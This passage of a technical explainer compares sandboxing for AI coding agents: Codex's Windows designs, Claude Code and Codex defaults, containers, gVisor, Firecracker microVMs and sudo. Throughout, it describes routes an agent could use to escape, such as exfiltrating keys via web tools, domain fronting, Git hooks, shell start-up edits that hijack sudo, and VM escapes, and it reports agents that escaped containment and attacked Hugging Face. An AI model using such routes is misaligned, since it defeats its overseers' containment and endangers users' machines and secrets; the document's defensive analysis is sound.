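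A third tool labels processes and files with integrity levels, and Windows blocks writes from a lower level to a higher one. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and given the project folder a low label, but then every other low-integrity process on the machine could have written to the project too.

#### The first design and its network problem

OpenAI's first design needed no administrator rights. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and each file has an access control list of the SIDs that may read or change it. A program can make up a SID that belongs to no real user. Codex created one called sandbox-write and gave it write access to the project folder, but not to .git or the settings folders inside it.

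Codex then launched each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and with this type, Windows allows a write only if both the user's account and at least one SID on a separate list in the token have permission. The list contained sandbox-write, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone. A command could therefore write to the project but not to the user's other files.

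Because of this list, a sandboxed command passes both checks in any folder on the machine that lets Everyone write to it. OpenAI's Codex guide *Windows* says the sandbox cannot fully protect such folders and advises users to correct the permissions.

The network was a more serious problem. Installing a firewall rule usually requires administrator rights, so Codex instead changed the settings that common tools read when they start. It directed web traffic to an address where nothing was listening, and put dummy programs ahead of the real SSH tools in the search order. This stopped ordinary Git commands and package installers. But a program that ignored the settings or opened its own connection could still reach the network, and Wiesen calls the protection advisory. The agent could read almost any file the user could, so a single hostile script might have been able to send the user's keys to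 an attacker.

#### Administrator rights at setup, fewer rights afterwards

Windows Firewall could block connections properly, but OpenAI found no way to restrict only the agent's commands without running them under a separate account. A firewall rule cannot match the made-up security identifier (SID) in a token. A rule for a program such as Python would also block the developer's own use of it, and a rule for the developer's account would block the developer's connections too.

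The later design creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing connections from the first account. Windows requires administrator rights to create accounts and firewall rules because they affect the whole machine, so Codex has to ask for those rights once during setup. After that, it runs commands with fewer rights, while the harness continues to run as an ordinary program under the user's account.

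To run the tests, the harness starts a small program called the command runner under one of the sandbox accounts. The runner makes a write-restricted token from its own token and starts the test command with the restricted one. OpenAI added the runner because Windows would not reliably let the harness, running as the real user, start a process with another account's restricted token. Setup encrypts the sandbox accounts' passwords and stores them where those accounts cannot read them, because an offline command might otherwise use the passwords to start another command under the online account.

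By default, one Windows user cannot read another's personal folder, so the new accounts would have kept the agent out of the developer's private files without further configuration. OpenAI deliberately removed this protection because it wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the user can. The setup program gives the new accounts permission to read the user's folder and several system folders.

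These changes stay on the machine, whereas a Seatbelt profile or a bubblewrap view lasts only as long as the command. Gadget Hacks reports that users in an online issue thread complained that SSH stopped accepting their private keys after Codex changed the keys' permissions, and that the extra permission entries remained after they removed Codex. These complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they are consistent with a design that edits permissions on real files.

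If setup fails, Codex can switch to the first design. OpenAI says common causes of failure include a declined administrator prompt and company policies against new accounts or firewall changes. A company that locks down its laptops may therefore end up with the weaker sandbox unless its IT staff approve the setup. Wiesen does not describe testing either design against an attacker.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

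The table compares the two products as their documentation describes them, before the user changes any settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Native Windows | No sandbox, so commands run without one | Its own sandbox, in a stronger and a weaker form |
| What commands can read (sandbox on) | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Nearly the whole computer |
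| What commands can write (sandbox on) | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user added | The project folder, temporary folders and any folders the user added |
| Protected inside writable folders | Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks and configuration | .git, .codex and .agents |
| Network (sandbox on) | Only through a proxy, with an empty list of allowed domains at first | Off |
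| If the sandbox cannot be set up as configured | Commands run without a sandbox | Codex uses a weaker sandbox or refuses the command |

The first row probably matters most. Someone who installs Claude Code and never opens its sandbox menu relies on permission prompts alone, and any command they approve runs with the full rights of their account. Codex users get a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends starting in a read-only mode if the project folder has no version control, which would make the agent's changes hard to undo.

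Both sandboxes restrict writing far more than reading. This suits programming work, since compilers and test tools load files from all over the machine and usually write to only a few places. Anthropic includes no built-in list of credential files to hide, so a sandboxed command can read SSH keys and cloud passwords until the user blocks them in the settings. Users can also block their personal folders entirely. Codex users can write a profile that blocks reading outside the project and a minimal set of system folders.

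Git can run small programs called hooks when a developer commits a change, and a hook planted by the agent would later run with the developer's full rights. Codex makes the entire .git folder read-only, so the agent cannot commit from inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects the hooks and the configuration but leaves the rest writable, so commits work. This approach needs more rules, such as one that stops a command from arranging files so that Git treats the project folder itself as a repository with its own hooks.

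#### Network defaults

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace without a connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all network connections except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and checks the name of each requested server against the allowed domains. When a command tries to reach a new domain, it waits until the user or, in some modes, the harness decides whether to allow it. Programs that cannot use a proxy, such as most database clients, fail even if the user has allowed the server.

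Codex starts with no network access, which is simpler and stricter than Claude Code's default. But a user who turns access on with the older sandbox settings gets unrestricted connections, unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature and list the permitted domains. The newer permission profiles, which OpenAI still labels as beta, also allow full access if the user enables the network without adding domain rules. In Claude Code, approving a server opens access only to that server.

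#### When the sandbox cannot start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a relay program called socat, and a fresh machine may have neither. If one is missing, or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. An older version of Anthropic's documentation mentions a warning when this happens, but a warning is of little use on an unattended server. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and any organisation that relies on the sandbox needs to turn it on.

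Codex takes the opposite approach on macOS. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it may use one of the weaker methods described above, and it refuses policies that those methods cannot express. Refusal makes some extra work for the user, who at least learns at once that the protection is missing. A command that runs unsandboxed usually succeeds, so nobody has a reason to check whether the sandbox was applied.

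### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and any processes they start, but its tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the University of Vermont's guidance for staff, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything. For example, if a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the file-reading tool can still open it. Blocking the folder in the permission settings works better because Claude Code applies that rule to both the tool and the sandbox.

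Hooks and local MCP servers have even more freedom, because they run with the user's full access. In Claude Code, a hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at set moments, for example after each edit. A local MCP server is a program that the harness starts to give the model extra tools, such as access to a database. If an MCP server will write files or start programs at the model's request, the model can use it to do what the sandbox forbids in the shell. Under Lampson's rule for confined programs, a helper that is not confined, such as this server, has to be trusted.

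The gap is the reverse of the one Li and colleagues found in Gemini CLI, where the file tool stayed inside the project folder but the shell did not. In both cases, two tools in the same harness have different rules for accessing the same file.

Codex's sandbox covers somewhat more. It applies to built-in file operations as well as the commands that Codex starts. Separate controls apply to MCP servers, connections to other apps, tools that control a browser or the desktop, and commands that a user has approved to run outside the sandbox.

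Anthropic's remedy for Claude Code is to isolate the harness itself. The whole Claude Code process can run inside the sandbox, which Anthropic publishes as a separate package, or inside a container or virtual machine. Hooks and MCP servers then have the same outer limits as the shell. These limits must allow the harness to reach the model and save its own settings, so they cannot be as tight as those around a single test command.

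### Why file and network limits need each other

Protecting secrets depends heavily on the network limit because the defaults allow so much reading. An injected instruction can make a command read the developer's SSH keys, but the command cannot send them anywhere without a network connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that the network limit also depends on restricting writes, since an agent that can write anywhere can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

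Claude Code has a setting that switches off the file limits but keeps the network limits. With it on, a sandboxed command can add a line to the developer's shell start-up file, replace a program the developer often runs, or edit Claude Code's settings. The network limits still apply to that command, but not to the developer's next terminal session, which will run whatever the command added to the start-up file. Claude Code ignores this setting when it comes from a project's own files, so a downloaded project cannot turn the file limits off.

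A network limit also depends on the proxy and its list of permitted servers. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the server name a program gives it but doesn't decrypt the traffic that follows. A program can therefore name a permitted server and reach a different one behind it, which is called domain fronting. A program can also misuse the permitted server itself. For example, if the list includes github.com, an injected command might upload stolen files to an attacker's repository there.

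The proxy runs on the host, so it can reach services that the command cannot. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. Someone who controlled an allowed name could point it at the developer's machine, where local services often accept requests from any caller. The proxy now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, except localhost if the user has allowed it. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI describes it as best-effort because a name can resolve to a different address after the check.

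Tools outside the sandbox can defeat the combination too. A command may read a key and print it, which sends it to the model. The model could then put the key in a web address and fetch that address with Claude Code's web tool. The sandbox's list of domains does not apply to that tool, so only the permission rules could stop the request.

Hiding secrets is safer than relying on the network limit to contain them. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of an access key, and its proxy inserts the real key only into requests to servers the user has chosen. The command never holds the key, though it can still misuse it at those servers. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the user has to list each secret. For keys stored in files, the placeholder works only on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to the file completely.

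When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in 2025, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its documentation now states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", which is a better description of the design. Anthropic also reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This is good evidence that the sandbox is convenient, and people may read the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the figure does not measure resistance to attack.

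### What the shared kernel leaves exposed

All of these sandboxes depend on the kernel they protect. Codex's seccomp filter on Linux restricts network calls, but the test command still has to open files, use memory and start processes, and the host's kernel handles those requests. A flaw in the kernel could defeat both the file and network limits. The same applies to Seatbelt on macOS and restricted tokens on Windows.

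The agent also shares the host's running services. Linux separates the agent from them better than macOS does, because a sandboxed command's network namespace gives it a private localhost, the address programs use to reach services on the same machine. On macOS, Claude Code blocks connections to localhost by default. A developer whose tests need a local server can allow them, but the command can then reach every service listening on localhost. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger that requires no password, which could act for the command outside the sandbox.

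A sandbox can be weaker when it runs inside a container. Bubblewrap normally gives a command a fresh view of the process list, but it cannot do this in an unprivileged container. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case that reuses the container's list, which exposes information about other processes. Anthropic recommends this mode only if the container already provides enough isolation on its own.

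These sandboxes also fall short of strict separation because an agent with real root is root on the host. The sandbox may still restrict a process that runs as root, but the agent could then call kernel functions that ordinary users cannot. A developer can use the tools described here to hide credentials, close the network and confine the harness, but the agent still shares the host's kernel and could attack it.

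## What do containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines each add?

A command in an ordinary container calls the host's kernel, just as a command under Seatbelt or bubblewrap does. A user-space kernel and a virtual machine both put a second kernel between the agent and the host. Suppose an agent runs a Python script that opens a text file in its working folder. The script makes the same system call in all three, but different code handles it, so different code has to fail before the agent can take over the host.

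### Opening the file in a standard container

The processes in a container are ordinary processes on the host. When the script makes a system call to open the file, the processor switches straight to the host's kernel. The container's seccomp filter runs first, and Docker's default filter allows the call because almost every program needs it. The kernel then looks up the file's path, starting from the container's root folder instead of the host's. It checks the permissions and finds the file in a layered file system, which places the container's changes over a read-only image. It then returns a number that the script uses to read the contents.

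The host's kernel does all of this work. The runtime is finished once it has created the container, and Docker's daemon isn't involved. An agent that can reach a single exploitable flaw in the kernel's code may therefore be able to take over the host.

Unlike the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, a container hides most of the developer's files from the agent by default. It starts from an image and includes a host folder only if somebody mounts it. Somebody therefore has to put the project's compilers, packages and settings into the image.

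### gVisor's kernel in user space

gVisor is an open-source project that Google started. Its central part, the Sentry, is a program that does much of a Linux kernel's work but runs without a kernel's privileges. When the script asks to open the file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry. The host's kernel may help to redirect the call, but it does not carry it out. The Sentry keeps its own records of processes, accounts, memory and open files, so it can look up the path and check the permissions itself.

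If the file's contents are on the host, a separate gVisor helper process, the Gofer, can open the file and hand it to the Sentry. In newer versions, the Sentry can also open the file directly, but only within the folders the operator has given the container. Either way, the host's kernel receives a request built by gVisor's code rather than the agent's own request.

A seccomp filter blocks host system calls that the Sentry does not need. An agent therefore usually needs two flaws to take over the host, one in the Sentry to gain control of that process and another in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach. A single flaw could still be enough, because one of the Sentry's normal requests might trigger a bug in the host's kernel. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in the Linux kernel, written mostly in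 C.

The extra work makes system calls slower. Podala Narasimha notes that the slowdown affects workloads that make many of them. A program that mostly does calculations rarely uses the Sentry, while a package installer that opens thousands of small files uses it constantly. Because the Sentry reimplements Linux, a program can also fail if it depends on something the Sentry lacks or does differently.

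Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in claude.ai, its chat product, in gVisor containers. The containers are on isolated infrastructure on the company's side, and their file system lasts for one session. This keeps the agent off the user's computer entirely, but the agent also cannot work on the files there.

### Firecracker's guest kernel and few devices

A virtual machine gives the script a complete guest kernel. The processor runs this kernel in a mode that lets it manage the guest's memory but not the host's. The script's request goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the path, checks the permissions against the guest's accounts and finds the file on a virtual disk. If the guest already has the needed data in memory, it can open the file without sending a request to the host.

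Otherwise, the guest's disk driver puts a request in shared memory and signals the host. The signal switches the processor from running the guest to running KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM notifies the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary host process that imitates the guest's hardware. The monitor reads the requested blocks from the host file that stores the virtual disk. The host's kernel therefore handles a request for disk blocks without receiving the path the script asked for, which stays inside the guest.

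AWS developed the Firecracker monitor for services such as Lambda, which runs customers' short programs. Older, general-purpose monitors such as QEMU can imitate a wide range of PC hardware, and every imitated device adds host code that processes input from the guest and could be attacked. Firecracker's original design had only five devices: a network card, a disk, a message channel to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller for shutting down the machine. Later versions added a few more, but still no display or sound card.

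A launcher called the jailer limits what an agent gains by exploiting one of the devices. The jailer starts as root and prepares a restricted environment with its own root directory, namespaces and resource limits. It then switches to an unprivileged account and replaces itself with Firecracker, which adds a seccomp filter. An agent that takes over the Firecracker process still needs another flaw, probably in the host's kernel, to get further. The jailer gives little protection against a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

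| | Standard container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that finds the file and checks permissions | The host's kernel | The Sentry | The guest's kernel |
| What reaches the host's kernel | The agent's own system call | A limited set of calls from the Sentry or the Gofer | Requests for disk blocks, and processor events that KVM handles |
| What must fail for the host to fall | Reachable code in the host's kernel | Usually the Sentry, then the host's kernel | KVM alone, or Firecracker and then the host's kernel |
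| What root gives the agent | Root on the host's kernel, within the container's restrictions | Root in the system that the Sentry presents | Root in the guest |

The last row matters most for strict separation, which assumes that the agent has root on its side of the boundary. With gVisor or a microVM, the owner can give the agent root without giving it root access to the host's kernel. Mapping a container's root to an unprivileged account reduces the problem, but the agent's system calls still go to the host's kernel.

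### Kata Containers and the cost of sharing a folder

Most operators already package their software as container images, but Firecracker runs virtual machines and has no built-in support for containers. Kata Containers runs these images in lightweight virtual machines, one for each pod (the unit in which Kubernetes starts one or more containers). Each virtual machine has its own kernel and a helper program that creates the containers. Operators can keep their images and Kubernetes commands, and choose between several virtual machine monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker.

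In some Kata setups, a host program serves the container's files to the guest, which sends requests to open particular files instead of reading blocks from a virtual disk. The host program must then prevent a misleading link or path from leading outside the shared folder. Any virtual machine that shares a folder with the host while the files in it change needs similar host code. Copying the project to a virtual disk avoids this, but the developer then has to copy the results back.

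### A kernel and a Docker daemon for each agent

Agents that build and test software often need Docker. An operator can give a containerised agent access to the host's Docker control socket or run a second Docker daemon inside a privileged container, but either choice gives the agent a route to root access on the host. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) quotes the company's documentation as saying that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon."

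Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by putting each agent in a microVM on the developer's computer, with its own kernel and its own Docker Engine, the software that builds and runs containers. The agent's image builds run on this private engine, which has no record of the host's containers. Deleting the sandbox also deletes its images. Sandboxes do not share stored image layers, so running several takes more disk space and may require downloading the same layers repeatedly.

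Docker Sandboxes gives the agent root and sudo inside the microVM so that it can install packages and run containers. The microVM is meant to keep the effects away from the host. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for the product and relies on the virtualisation features of macOS, Windows or Linux, so Firecracker's record and performance figures do not apply to Docker Sandboxes.

Web traffic leaves the microVM through a proxy on the host, which decrypts it, applies the user's network policy and encrypts it again. Like Claude Code's proxy, it can also insert access keys, which stay in the host's keychain. Connections that are not web traffic, such as SSH, need a rule for the address and port, and some types of traffic cannot leave at all. The user picks one of three policies at the first login. The loosest allows everything except certain address ranges such as private networks,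 so a microVM with a strong boundary around the kernel can still have very open network access.

Docker acknowledges the largest remaining gap, which is that the sandbox shares the project folder with the host, so changes on one side immediately appear on the other. The microVM does not make those files safe for the developer to run later on the host.

### Kubernetes runtime classes and Agent Sandbox

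In Kubernetes, the RuntimeClass setting selects the container runtime for a workload. An administrator can use it to run ordinary services with runc and agent code with gVisor or Kata, as long as the machines have those runtimes installed. The container images often don't need to change.

Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for workloads that run as a single copy and keep their state, as an agent's working environment often does. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* reports that Agent Sandbox can shut down an idle sandbox and later resume it with its state intact. The project's extensions keep a pool of sandboxes ready so a new session does not wait for one to start. The chosen runtime still provides the isolation. Unless someone selects gVisor or Kata, the agent runs under the cluster's default runtime, which is often runc.

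Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session because something planted during one user's session could affect the next user. Resuming an old sandbox goes against this advice but is convenient for one developer on one project. An operator who serves many users should keep each user's sandbox separate and delete it after the session.

### How much time and memory the second kernel costs

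According to Cloud Native Now, the Firecracker project reports that its microVMs boot in less than 125 milliseconds, have less than 5 MiB of memory overhead each, and can be created at a rate of up to 150 per second on one host. These figures describe a small machine under favourable conditions. The boot time is for a minimal Linux guest and excludes starting the agent's own tools. The memory figure covers Firecracker's process but not the guest's kernel and programs. An agent that compiles a large project may use several gigabytes in any sandbox, so the 5 MiB is negligible by comparison.

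Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* gives a start-up time of hundreds of milliseconds for microVMs, without naming the hardware. The article uses krun, a runtime that starts each container from the Podman container tool in a microVM. Docker says only that Docker Sandboxes start "in seconds". These delays are negligible for a developer who works with an agent all afternoon, but they add up for a service that creates dozens of sandboxes a minute for short tasks, which is why Agent Sandbox offers a pool.

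The most concrete recent measurement of slowdown is a small test that Docker published in May 2026. A member of Docker's Captain programme built the container image for his blog on the host and again in a microVM sandbox, with the build cache turned off both times. The computer was apparently a Mac with an Apple processor. The build took 104.62 seconds on the host and 88.58 seconds in the sandbox, about 15% less. The tester treats the difference as noise and concludes that the microVM adds essentially no overhead to the build.

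The test is too weak for that conclusion. If a 16-second difference between runs can be noise, the same noise could hide a slowdown of similar size. The "host" build also probably ran in a virtual machine, because macOS cannot run Linux containers on its own kernel and Docker on a Mac normally runs them in a Linux virtual machine. The result suggests that a Mac user who already works with Docker will notice little change for this kind of build. The test did not measure the slowdown on a Linux laptop, where ordinary containers run directly on the host's kernel.

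Vendors also make broader claims. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* describes the security company Edera's virtual machine product as having "near-zero overhead", but gives no workload or hardware for the figure. A buyer should ask for a test on the programs the agent will run, including one that handles many small files, because a calculation-heavy benchmark would show little slowdown on almost any of these systems.

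Compatibility problems may take up more of a developer's time than the slowdown does. During the Docker test, a program in the build failed because its memory allocator was built for 4 KB memory pages and the sandbox used 16 KB pages. The build produced all 354 of the blog's pages but ended with an error, and the tester spent 30 minutes finding the cause. Fedora Magazine warns that krun's default memory allowance is too small for coding agents, so the system may kill their processes. It also warns that krun ignores the user account set in the image and starts as root. Anyone who expected the agent to run as an ordinary user would have to notice and correct this.

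Virtual machines are also harder to use with graphics processors and on some cloud servers. An agent that trains models needs a graphics processor, and giving a virtual machine direct access to one takes extra setup and exposes more hardware to the guest. Many cloud servers are virtual machines, and some do not allow other virtual machines to run inside them. gVisor can still run on these servers because it does not need hardware virtualisation.

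### Virtual machines can fail too

A virtual machine keeps the agent from directly reaching most of the host's kernel, but the agent can still reach KVM and the monitor's emulated devices. If one of those devices mishandles a request from the guest, an agent with root in the guest may be able to run code in the monitor. Root helps because it lets the agent replace the guest's drivers and make requests that no normal driver would.

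In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested virtual machines against agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that the agents repeatedly escaped from ordinary virtual machines, and attributes the escapes to kernel flaws. Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much exposed code to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Running the machine with a display added more code that an agent could exploit.

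The display example supports keeping the device list short, as Firecracker does. A coding agent that works through a shell has no use for a virtual screen, a sound card or a shared clipboard, and an operator can turn them off in most virtual machine software. Removing them does not help if the flaw is in KVM, so the host's kernel and the monitor still need prompt updates.

### Is a carefully configured container enough?

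The dispute is about a container with few capabilities, a seccomp filter, mapped accounts and narrow mounts, running on a patched kernel. Nobody in it recommends a privileged container with the host's files mounted inside.

NVIDIA's red team recommends virtualisation, which gives the agent a separate kernel, but does not require it. Its mandatory controls are limits on outgoing connections, on writing outside the project folder and on changing configuration files. This ranking makes sense for the threat NVIDIA has in mind, an injected instruction that steals data or plants a command. Such an attack seldom needs a kernel flaw if the network is open and the right files are writable.

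Others choose the level of isolation by what the agent does. In Superuser, the magazine of the foundation behind Kata, Janet Kuo says that agents which run generated code or shell commands need strict sandboxing, while an agent that only summarises text may be fine in a standard container. akingscote (2026), a security engineer, writes in *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents but not for testing models' hacking abilities. For testing agents, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly offers a Docker option for getting started easily, a Kubernetes option for complex environments and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

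The argument against relying on containers is that they share a kernel, which becomes riskier as the number of agents grows. Edera's founder, Alex Zenla, argues in LinuxInsider that when thousands of sessions run on one kernel, each is a potential attacker against it. One successful kernel attack could expose the secrets of every customer on the machine. Zenla's company sells an alternative to sharing a kernel, but her reasoning holds regardless of its product. A provider that runs strangers' agents side by side has more to lose from a kernel flaw than a developer who runs a single agent. Marchand and colleagues note that large providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while local tools and open-source agents often use Docker for its performance and compatibility.

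Docker cites this choice by providers as evidence that the industry is converging on virtual machines for agents, but its list includes Modal, a cloud service that uses gVisor, which is not a virtual machine. The list also includes Kata, which dates from 2017, well before coding agents. These systems all use a second kernel, which providers wanted for running strangers' code long before language models were writing it.

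The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face ran in containers without internet access, but the operators let them use an internal package service. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet through it. A microVM connected to the same service would have left the same way out, so the case is weak support for Cloud Native Now's conclusion that the container was not enough. Better configuration could have narrowed the agents' access to the service, but it could not have removed a flaw nobody knew about. That weakens the explanation in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, in which the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, blames poor configuration. The escape is good evidence that a helper outside the sandbox is part of the boundary, as Lampson's rule implies, but it provides little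 evidence about which kernel the agent should have.

The TechRadar article also describes a scoring system from March 2026 that could make such arguments more precise. It grades seven parts of a sandbox, including compute isolation, the network and credentials, for strength from 0 to 4. A restriction that the agent can ignore gets 1, which would fit the network settings in OpenAI's first Windows design. Restrictions that the kernel enforces and the process cannot undo, such as seccomp filters, get 3. A carefully configured container can therefore score well. But the grade is based on how a restriction works and does not measure how likely the code behind it is to contain a flaw, which is what the two sides disagree about.

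The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox. Its scale of compute isolation runs from an agent running beside other workloads without any isolation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk they can accept before choosing controls to match. Because an agent might find a flaw in one control, it also advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of the configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC wants the agent's commands, the supporting services and the model to run separately where possible.

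The usual objections to stronger isolation are performance and compatibility. Anthropic tells developers who build on Claude that isolation methods trade security against performance and operational complexity. OpenAI decided against Windows Sandbox for similar practical reasons. The performance objection looks fairly weak for long coding sessions because microVMs start quickly, although good measurements of slowdown are scarce. The compatibility objection is stronger, because a developer whose build fails in the microVM may go back to running the agent directly on the laptop, which is worse than using a decent container.

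Even a carefully configured container is not enough for strict separation, because the agent could escape through an undiscovered flaw in the part of the shared kernel it can reach. The benchmark by Marchand and colleagues cannot show how much safer a virtual machine would be, because it tests only known weaknesses and excludes hypervisor escapes. The main argument for adding a second kernel is therefore that it exposes less host code to the agent.

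An operator can often get a virtual machine's isolation and keep familiar container images and tools by running a standard container inside a virtual machine. This helps most if the virtual machine holds only one agent's work. If several agents share a virtual machine, an agent that breaks out of its container can still reach the others' files and credentials, even though the host is safe. akingscote instead prefers to run gVisor inside a Kubernetes cluster that also monitors system calls and network traffic. Each layer adds something to install, update and check, so the extra work is easier to justify for a company running many unattended agents than for a developer who watches a single agent and can delete its machine afterwards.

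## What happens when an agent can use sudo?

A developer usually gives an agent sudo to solve one problem. For example, the agent is setting up a project, a system library is missing, and the package manager can't install it without root. The task needs root for a few seconds and for one purpose, but sudo runs a whole program as root, and that program can then do anything root can.

### How sudo works

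Sudo is a setuid program owned by root, so the kernel runs it with root's privileges whoever starts it. Sudo then checks whether the caller may use those privileges. According to the tutorial site Baeldung, a user needs an entry in /etc/sudoers. An entry specifies who may run which commands, on which machine and as which account. It often names a group instead of a person, and on a typical Linux desktop the first account belongs to a group that may run any command.

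If an entry matches, sudo normally asks for the caller's own password to check that the account's owner is at the keyboard, not just a program running under the account. Sudo then runs the command as root and remembers the successful check for a few minutes, usually only in that terminal. An administrator can also write an entry that needs no password. Many cloud providers' Linux images have such an entry for the first account, covering every command, because people log in to these machines with keys instead of passwords.

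### What the agent inherits

The agent's commands run under the developer's account, so sudo applies the developer's sudoers entries to them. If the developer has no entry, sudo rejects the agent's commands. If the entry requires a password, the agent needs that password, and it may not even reach the prompt because many harnesses run commands without a terminal. *Handling Privileged Scripts Without TTY* (Stavar, 2025) warns that sudo prompts can fail or corrupt input inside Codex CLI. In December 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor filed a bug report because the editor's agent could not run commands that need sudo (vibe-qa, 2025). The missing terminal keeps the agent from root only by accident, and a harness update could supply one.

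Sudo caches a successful password check for a few minutes, which is easy to overlook. If a developer installs something with sudo and then starts an agent in the same terminal, the agent can use sudo without a password during that time, as long as the harness keeps its commands attached to that terminal. A passwordless sudoers entry gives the agent the same power permanently, and extends it to every test, build script and downloaded package the agent runs.

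Some developers paste their password into the conversation so the agent can continue. This sends the password to the model's provider and probably saves it in a log file on the developer's machine. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, expects such logs to become valuable targets because people paste secrets into sessions so often. Stavar's alternative is a script that opens a separate desktop window for the password, which keeps it away from the agent. But the user approves the whole script, and may not know what they have approved if the agent can edit it.

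Requiring a password for sudo is weak protection when the agent runs under the developer's account, even if the agent never sees the password. Shahin points out in *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents* that an agent could change the developer's shell start-up file so that the next time the developer uses sudo, it also does something for the agent. A sandbox can prevent this by denying the agent write access to that file.

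Burke's *claude-sudo* openly gives the agent sudo access. It creates a temporary passwordless sudoers entry, turns on command logging and starts Claude Code. Burke intends it for throwaway machines, where it is a reasonable convenience. On a machine worth keeping, the time limit and the logging offer little protection, because an agent with root can write itself a lasting entry and edit the log before the session ends.

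### Why a short list of commands can still mean full root

Listing only a few commands in sudoers doesn't guarantee least privilege, because sudo checks a command only when it starts. After that, the program runs as root, and the list doesn't limit what it does.

Many everyday programs can start other programs. Text editors and the viewers that show long text one page at a time can open a shell, and an interpreter such as Python runs whatever code it receives. If sudo's list of permitted programs includes any of these, the agent can run any command as root. Sudo has an option that tries to stop a permitted program from starting others, but it doesn't stop the program from writing files. An archive tool that runs as root can unpack a file into any folder on the machine, including the one where sudo keeps its entries.

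Alderson finds the same weakness in the lists of allowed commands that harnesses use. If a rule allows only the project's test command, the agent can still write a test that deletes the home folder and then run it. A similar sudo rule would give root access to any code the agent writes.

A sudoers entry can also fix a command's arguments, which helps if it fixes all of them. Administrators often use wildcards instead, and these can match far more than the administrator intended. The safest entry names one script that takes no arguments, that only root can edit, and that reads nothing the agent can change.

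An early container setup for OpenAI's Codex had roughly this kind of entry in sudoers. It let the container's ordinary user run a script as root to set up a firewall that allowed connections to OpenAI's servers. In *fix*, an April 2025 change to Codex's code, Bolin (2025) calls the entry unnecessary because the launcher outside the container can start the script inside as root. Bolin deleted the entry and removed sudo from the image. The script still sets the firewall's rules, but the agent can no longer run it.

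### Taking sudo away

Leaving an account out of sudoers does not entirely protect the host, because the account can still start sudo, which runs as root before it refuses the request. In June 2025, sudo's developers released version 1.9.17p1 to fix two flaws. The more serious one, in a seldom-used option that makes sudo work from a different root folder, let an ordinary local user become root without any entry in sudoers. The other let a user apply an entry written for another machine, which mainly affected organisations that copy one sudoers file to many servers. An agent that could not start sudo with root's rights could not have exploited either flaw, even before the update.

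The no_new_privs flag prevents an agent from gaining root through sudo. Sudo still starts, but without root privileges, so it exits with an error regardless of what sudoers allows. Leaving sudo and other setuid programs out of the image has much the same effect, as long as nobody installs one later.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, combines these measures. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* (2026), a policy file sets the user and group the agent runs as, both named "sandbox" by default. OpenShell rejects the policy if either is set to root, by name or as the number 0. The sandbox contains no sudo and no setuid program that the agent can reach. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that help with privilege escalation, and Landlock keeps the agent from running programs outside the permitted folders.

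Rejecting root in the policy guards against mistakes by the administrator as much as actions by the agent. An administrator trying to fix a failing installation cannot switch the agent to root and forget to switch it back. However, the agent also cannot install system packages during a session.

NVIDIA claims that this leaves the agent with "no path to privilege escalation", but offers no test results. The claim is reasonable for sudo and setuid programs, but an agent could exploit a kernel flaw without either. An agent without sudo could also get a program with more privileges to act for it, if somebody has given it access to one.

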